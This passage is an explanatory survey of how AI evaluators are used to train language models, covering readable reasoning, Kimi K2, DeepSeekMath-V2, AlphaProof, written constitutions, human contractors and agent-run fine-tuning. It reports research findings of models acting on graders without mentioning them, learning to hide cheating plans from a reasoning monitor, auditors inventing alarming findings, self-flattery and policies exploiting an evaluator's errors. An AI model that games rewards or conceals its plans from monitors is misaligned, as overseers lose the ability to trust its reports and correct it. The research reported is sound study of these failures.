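So a trait could in principle pass through scores alone. An ordinary judge, however, usually doesn't give such fine-grained scores and just picks the better of two answers according to written instructions. A fondness for cats may not affect which list of numbers it picks, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that the trait would pass to the student. A direct test would have a cat-loving evaluator choose between number sequences written by a neutral student, train the student on those choices, and then ask the student for its favourite animal. Repeating this with an evaluator from another model family would show whether the shared starting point mattered.

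### Whether reasoning stays readable

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and this text is one of the few places to look for signs of their aims. Reward training does not by itself keep this text readable. After pretraining, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. Its rewards came from rules that checked the final answer and the format, not from an AI judge. It became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was often hard to follow and mixed languages.

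DeepSeek first trained the full R1 model on readable examples and later added a reward for keeping to one language, both to make its output easier to read. The language reward slightly lowered accuracy. Human-style examples had therefore taught a readability that correct answers didn't require, and training without such examples needs another way to teach it. An AI evaluator could reward clarity, which a program that checks answers can't easily do.

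Later models mostly stayed in one language, but their reasoning could still be hard to understand. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that checkpoints from the same o3 run used words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways that were hard to interpret.

Reasoning can also be readable yet omit considerations that affect a model's behaviour. When Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 checkpoints on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least 7% of the transcripts therefore contained such an action with no mention of the grader in the reasoning. The same paper reviews Anthropic's measurements of models' internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader, even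 where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning increased over the course of training. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

Training a model on an AI evaluator's grades of its reasoning can teach it to hide plans to cheat. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a model read a coding agent's reasoning and flag plans to cheat, which the agent often stated openly. When the researchers made these flags part of the reward, cheating fell at first. With heavier training, the agent learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

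That result counts against the proposal to protect a model's motives by scoring its whole chain of reasoning, at least when training is heavy. A developer can instead use the judge only to monitor the reasoning and leave its scores out of the reward. The reasoning then stays more informative, but the judge's scores no longer correct the model directly, so people have to decide what to do about the problems it finds.

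### Good and bad conduct learned from AI judges

Some experiments trained a model on rewards from an AI evaluator and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it hadn't established.

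Rosu and Wang fixed much of this by having the judge compare two investigations of the same target, and by using half of each training batch to teach the auditor not to raise false alarms. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The targets with nothing wrong were essential for keeping false alarms low. They worked as a kind of answer key because the researchers knew which models had a planted behaviour.

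Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed the standards altogether. A small Qwen model answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with 600 updates per run. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen. The trained versions took on identities ranging from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China", some claimed to have feelings, and one ended up writing hyphenated nonsense. Another praised its own answers as "a full Band 10/10". The claims about feelings mean little, because many versions answered yes to any question. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and a model with 2 billion parameters is a poor guide to large ones. But the runs suggest that self-evaluation alone doesn't keep a model's character stable, and that small early differences can determine what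 it becomes.

When developers do specify standards, AI-judged training can improve a model's behaviour substantially, as Constitutional AI did for harmlessness and Meta's evaluator did during pretraining. OpenAI has since tried to train good character more broadly. It used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations in health, education, law and other fields to reward traits such as honesty, humility about what the model knows, and openness to correction. The resulting model scored higher on more than 80% of over 50 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour than a model that received the same amount of computing. A model presumably did much of the grading, since such traits have no answer key, but OpenAI hasn't released the details of its training environments.

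In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 training steps. The benefits extended to subjects outside the training data, and the model resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

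These gains count against Byrnes's expectation only if they reflect the model's aims. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that had learned to recognise what graders reward would also score well on alignment tests. Resisting a harmful persona is somewhat better evidence, because the prompt pushes against the trained behaviour, though a reward-seeking model might take that for a test as well. For a more direct check, researchers could use the contrastive documents to teach one copy of a model trained for honesty that graders no longer reward honesty, and see whether that copy still keeps its promises.

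## What AI developers do in practice

Developers of large commercial models now routinely use AI evaluators, but mostly alongside human data. They first trained all the systems described here on large amounts of human text, then used AI evaluations during fine-tuning. The developers have described what the evaluators do, how they keep them accurate and where people still contribute.

### A model that ranks its own answers

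Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, pretrained its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it with two kinds of reward, which it describes in *Kimi K2* (2025). For mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, the rewards come mainly from known answers and tests. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no answer key, so K2 grades its own work:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
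2. The same model, acting as a critic, compares the responses in pairs using written rubrics. Some rubrics state Moonshot's basic values for the assistant, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and the company's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction.
3. The comparisons produce a ranking, which becomes the reward.
4. Throughout training, the critic also learns from the policy's attempts at tasks with checkable results.

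Moonshot uses the last step to try to stop the critic's errors from reinforcing themselves. If the critic ranks a wrong answer to a maths problem above a correct one, the answer key reveals the mistake. Poems have no answer key, so the method relies on training in mathematics also improving the critic's judgement of poetry. This is plausible for some faults. A critic trained to detect contradictions in calculations may also detect them in essays, but an answer key will not correct a bias towards long essays.

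People still supplied a lot of the training material. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference datasets, some public and some its own. Experts annotated questions and answers, human programmers had written many of the tests, and during reinforcement learning the policy was also trained to imitate a set of good, hand-picked examples. Models did more of the work when Moonshot trained K2 to use software tools. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and had models write tasks with rubrics, simulate the users and judge the attempts. For programming, it added environments that ran real code, because a simulation can be wrong about what a program does.

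In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard where users vote without knowing which model wrote each answer. Self-grading therefore didn't prevent K2 from writing answers that people liked. The ranking doesn't show whether self-grading helped, because the other models differed from K2 in many other ways.

Moonshot trained its next model, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), using AI evaluators in more places, but kept the external checks. For example, a test might check whether a program works, while an AI evaluator grades how it looks and how well it follows the instructions. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics so that the model couldn't adapt to just one. The fine-tuning data also still included human annotation.

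DeepSeek took a similar route with DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), an outside summary of the system, reports that on tasks that are hard to check, the model judges its own outputs and trains on writing and judging together, with "minimal human annotation". This came after pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in different fields, then merged them through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes an output and learns from the probabilities a specialist assigns at each token. Those probabilities carry far more information than a single score for the whole output, so the pipeline didn't depend on verdicts alone.

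### DeepSeek's proof verifier

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final number to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained one model to check proofs and rewarded another for writing proofs that pass. It is one of the most detailed public accounts of how a developer phased out human judgements:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems from a mathematics website and had a DeepSeek model write proofs.
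2. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. A rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0.
3. A verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score.
4. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Experts therefore scored the verifier's criticisms too, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to do the same. Its score then became part of the verifier's reward.
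5. The proof writer trained to earn high scores from the verifier.

The proof writer also had to assess its own proof. Leaving out a check on the format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gave itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. A writer with a fatally flawed proof earns nothing by calling it perfect and up to 0.24 by admitting the flaw. With a proof that has minor gaps, it can earn up to 0.62 by admitting them and at most 0.50 by denying them.

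Shao and colleagues added the second term because the writer tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes. This tendency is direct evidence against letting a policy grade itself without first training it to judge.

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. DeepSeek then automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every alleged fault. A proof got the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses, or 1 if no analysis found a real fault. DeepSeek sent the remaining proofs to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

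Repeated analysis works well against the fresh errors of the earlier worked example. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 of them all miss it is

$$0.9^{64} \approx 0.001$$

But repetition can't help with a flaw that the verifier never detects. The procedure would label the flawed proof correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept similar proofs. DeepSeek found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which is reassuring about two rounds but weaker evidence about what would happen over twenty.

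Experts also graded the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds. Because people were the final judges, these results are strong evidence that a trained AI evaluator can improve a difficult skill. The remaining human contributions were the pretraining text, the contest problems and the experts' early scores, which set the standard for the automatic labels.

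### AlphaProof's external check

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step, so its reward doesn't depend on opinion, just as a win or a loss didn't for AlphaZero. Nobody has to train the checker or retrain it as the policy improves, and the policy can't earn a reward with a persuasive but invalid argument.

AlphaProof still needed human mathematics. It needed the roughly 100,000 human proofs that Silver and Sutton mention, as well as human-written problems to practise on, which DeepMind had a model translate into Lean. The checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. A mistranslation does little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still practise on the resulting problem, but it matters more when someone wants the original problem solved. For the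 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the six.

DeepSeek's verifier, by contrast, can assess proofs written in ordinary language, including ones that would be laborious to formalise, but its scores are only learned judgements. Most tasks developers care about, such as giving advice or writing clearly, also have to be judged this way, and the experts who would supply the first scores agree even less about them than about proofs.

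### Written rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's current method grew out of Constitutional AI. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which includes reasons for its principles. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. People at the company are therefore responsible for the standard the evaluator applies. Anthropic also still lists human feedback among its training methods.

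OpenAI uses written rules in a method it calls deliberative alignment, which it described in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. A model given the company's safety rules writes reasoning and answers to risky requests. A judge model, also given the rules, selects the best examples for the model being trained to imitate and later supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. People write the rules but not the example answers. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI hides the trained model's reasoning from the judge to reduce the incentive for reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI has disclosed much less about how it rewards good writing or advice than about this safety training.

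| System | The evaluator's job | What anchors it | Human data that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Ranks the model's own answers to open-ended prompts | Rubrics, preference data and tasks with known results | Text, many tasks and answer keys, some rubrics |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Scores proofs and checks criticisms of them | Experts' scores from the early rounds | Text, contest problems, those early scores |
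| AlphaProof | None: a program checks the proofs | The rules of formal logic | Text, human proofs, human-written problems |
| Claude | Ranks responses | The constitution | Text, human feedback |
| OpenAI's o-series, safety training | Selects examples and supplies rewards | Written safety rules | Text, the rules |

### The people who still do the grading

Human grading remains a large business. In a September article for the news site 404 Media, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. In one project, hundreds of them read real conversations with ChatGPT, then rate and criticise its replies, partly to catch flattery.

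The rules forbid contractors to use AI for this work, and some have lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor told Cox it was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". The rules even ban grammar checkers and AI translation for those who review other contractors' work. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, said human expertise and judgement are "essential to the ongoing advancement of AI".

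So OpenAI was still paying for human judgements on a large scale in September 2026, and its suppliers thought it mattered that the judgements were really human. If a model's verdict were just as good, it would make little sense to pay a person and then dismiss them for passing it on. (A firm that sells human expertise does have its own commercial reason to say that expertise is essential.)

The report doesn't show what share of the training signal comes from these people. OpenAI might use their ratings directly as rewards, to train a reward model, or only to test AI judges and finished models. Testing alone could require many graders, because Dorner and colleagues' theorem limits how far an AI judge can replace human labels when developers measure their strongest models. No one compared models trained on genuine ratings with models trained on the AI-assisted ones, so it is unknown how much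 harm the rule-breakers did.

It is also unclear how much of the "human" data people actually produced. Some contractors were caught using AI, but others may not have been, and reviewers can only look for clues such as repeated words and suspiciously quick work. Ratings that do come from people can also be worthless. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. In practice, AI evaluators have to beat this kind of data. Careful expert judgement is a harder standard to meet, but developers may not always be able to buy it.

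### AI agents that fine-tune a model

AI systems have also begun to run training themselves, choosing the data and deciding whether the result is an improvement. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the job that a fine-tuning team normally does. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

Each agent ran on a different leading model, but all of them trained the same pretrained NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. Each had 1,000 GPU-hours and up to six days. The agents selected the data, wrote the training code and chose which version to submit. People then typed in questions, saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better answer.

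All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, scored about the same as NVIDIA's own fine-tuned version after the researchers corrected the ratings for length and formatting (1,095 and 1,094). Without the correction, NVIDIA's version led by 21 points. All the agents relied on other people's data, fine-tuning on public collections of instructions and answers. Six then trained on preferences, often from public sets such as UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the answers.

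The agents chose their submissions using tests they had written themselves, which ranged from 8 prompts to 1,400 questions. These tests could be badly misleading about what people would like. The Gemini 3.8 Flash agent stopped after 12 hours because its model had answered 59 of 60 test questions correctly, but people ranked that model seventh out of ten. The DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent replaced its submission only when a new version won at least two of its three tests, and voters ranked its model last. Half of that model's answers in the arena were no longer than 61 tokens, and the tests evidently didn't penalise such short answers enough.

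For the overall correlations, the researchers compared the votes with outside benchmarks, not with the agents' own tests. Across the ten models, progress on benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, on which an AI judge grades chat answers. Results on two mathematics competitions had almost no correlation with the votes or a slightly negative one.

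Part of the agreement in the WildBench figure may come from a shared preference for long answers, since the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes and AI judges often favour long answers too. The figure may therefore be weaker evidence for AI evaluators than it first appears. Ten models are also too few to rank the benchmarks reliably against one another.

### What the votes added

In the second stage, each agent received the votes from between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in the corrected ratings. The median gain was 28 points, enough to raise a model's expected share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to about 54%. DeepSeek's model gained 172 points, and its median answer grew to 508 tokens. Its agent had not found the problem with answer length before receiving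 the votes, although it could have done so without human feedback.

Benchmark scores barely changed, and the changes had no clear relationship with changes in the votes. This suggests that the second stage mostly affected how the models answered, not what they could do. It also had an unwanted effect on the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, whose score on a test of harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions never mentioned safety, and votes from people asking everyday questions give little information about it.

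Huang, Wang and colleagues conclude that human feedback helped most of the agents. That is plausible, especially for DeepSeek's model, but no agent spent the three extra days without the votes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the additional training. Also, every gain is measured against NVIDIA's version, which joined only on the third of the first arena's four days. If its first rating was too high by chance, all ten models would seem to improve in the second stage.

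### Predicting experiments instead of running them

An evaluator can also judge research ideas before anyone tries them, though models did this poorly in *TASTE*. LM2LM, a system from October 2026, makes such judgements more reliable by occasionally running the experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose changes to how a language model learns, such as changes to its architecture or optimiser.

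The true test of a proposal is to train a model with it and measure the loss. Lin and colleagues estimate that doing this for 25,600 proposals would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Their method needs far fewer runs:

1. The researchers run 100 experiments and put the results in the prompt of GPT-6 Sol, which serves as the evaluator and never changes its parameters.
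2. The policy, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, reads about a task and some earlier results, and writes eight proposals.
3. The evaluator predicts how much each proposal would reduce the loss, and the prediction becomes the reward.
4. At three points in training, the researchers run the proposals that the evaluator rates most highly and add the true results to its prompt. This brings the total to 200 runs.

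If $\hat g$ is the predicted reduction in loss and $\tau$ is a typical size of reduction for that task, the main part of the reward is

$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\hat g}{\tau},\,-6,\,6\right)$$

The clipping limits the damage from one wild prediction. The full reward also favours unusual proposals and penalises copies of earlier ones.

The researchers tested the trained policy by running its proposals on new tasks. For ordinary language models, the policy's proposals reduced the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.0065 for those of its evaluator, GPT-6 Sol. The policy had become better than its evaluator at proposing experiments, as supporters of AI evaluators hope will happen. It also outperformed GPT-6 Sol on a family of models that the researchers had kept out of training.

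The real runs were most valuable later in training. With only the first 100 results, the evaluator initially ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time, but this fell to 37%, below chance, as the policy learned to write proposals that the evaluator overrated. With the updates, accuracy was still 61% at the end. In one case, the evaluator predicted that a certain change of optimiser would help, but it did harm. Without correction, the share of relevant proposals containing this change rose from 30% to 79%. After the first real runs exposed the error, the share fell to 8%.

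The researchers got the 0.017 reduction by running the proposals the evaluator scored highest. Running a random selection of the policy's current proposals gave a reduction of only 0.011. A developer who wants to spot-check an AI evaluator should therefore look first at the outputs it scores highest. Even without later updates, an evaluator that received 200 results at the start led to a reduction of 0.015, at least up to the point where the researchers made this comparison.

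The researchers could correct the evaluator only because every proposal had a measurable result, so this method would not work when an evaluator judges research on a problem that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Why the developers' evidence is hard to interpret

Developers choose what to publish, and they have little reason to describe an evaluator they tried and abandoned. They are also more likely to leave out ordinary human labour than new methods. For example, internal documents and interviews revealed the size of OpenAI's contractor workforce. A company could describe its AI grading system accurately without mentioning that it still depends on thousands of people.

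None of these developers has trained a comparable model without human data. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's results show that a model can judge much of its own work after pretraining on trillions of tokens, but not how well it would judge after pretraining on a tenth of that text. A cheaper experiment would be to leave out only the human preference data, which would show whether the critic in Kimi K2 still needs that data once it can learn from checkable tasks.

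Developers also change many things between one model and the next. Kimi K2 combined self-grading with a new optimiser, thousands of artificial tools and a large collection of programming tasks, so its overall success can't be credited to any one of them. The smaller LM2LM experiment gives better evidence on a narrower question, because the researchers kept the policy and training method fixed and varied only the real results that the evaluator could see.
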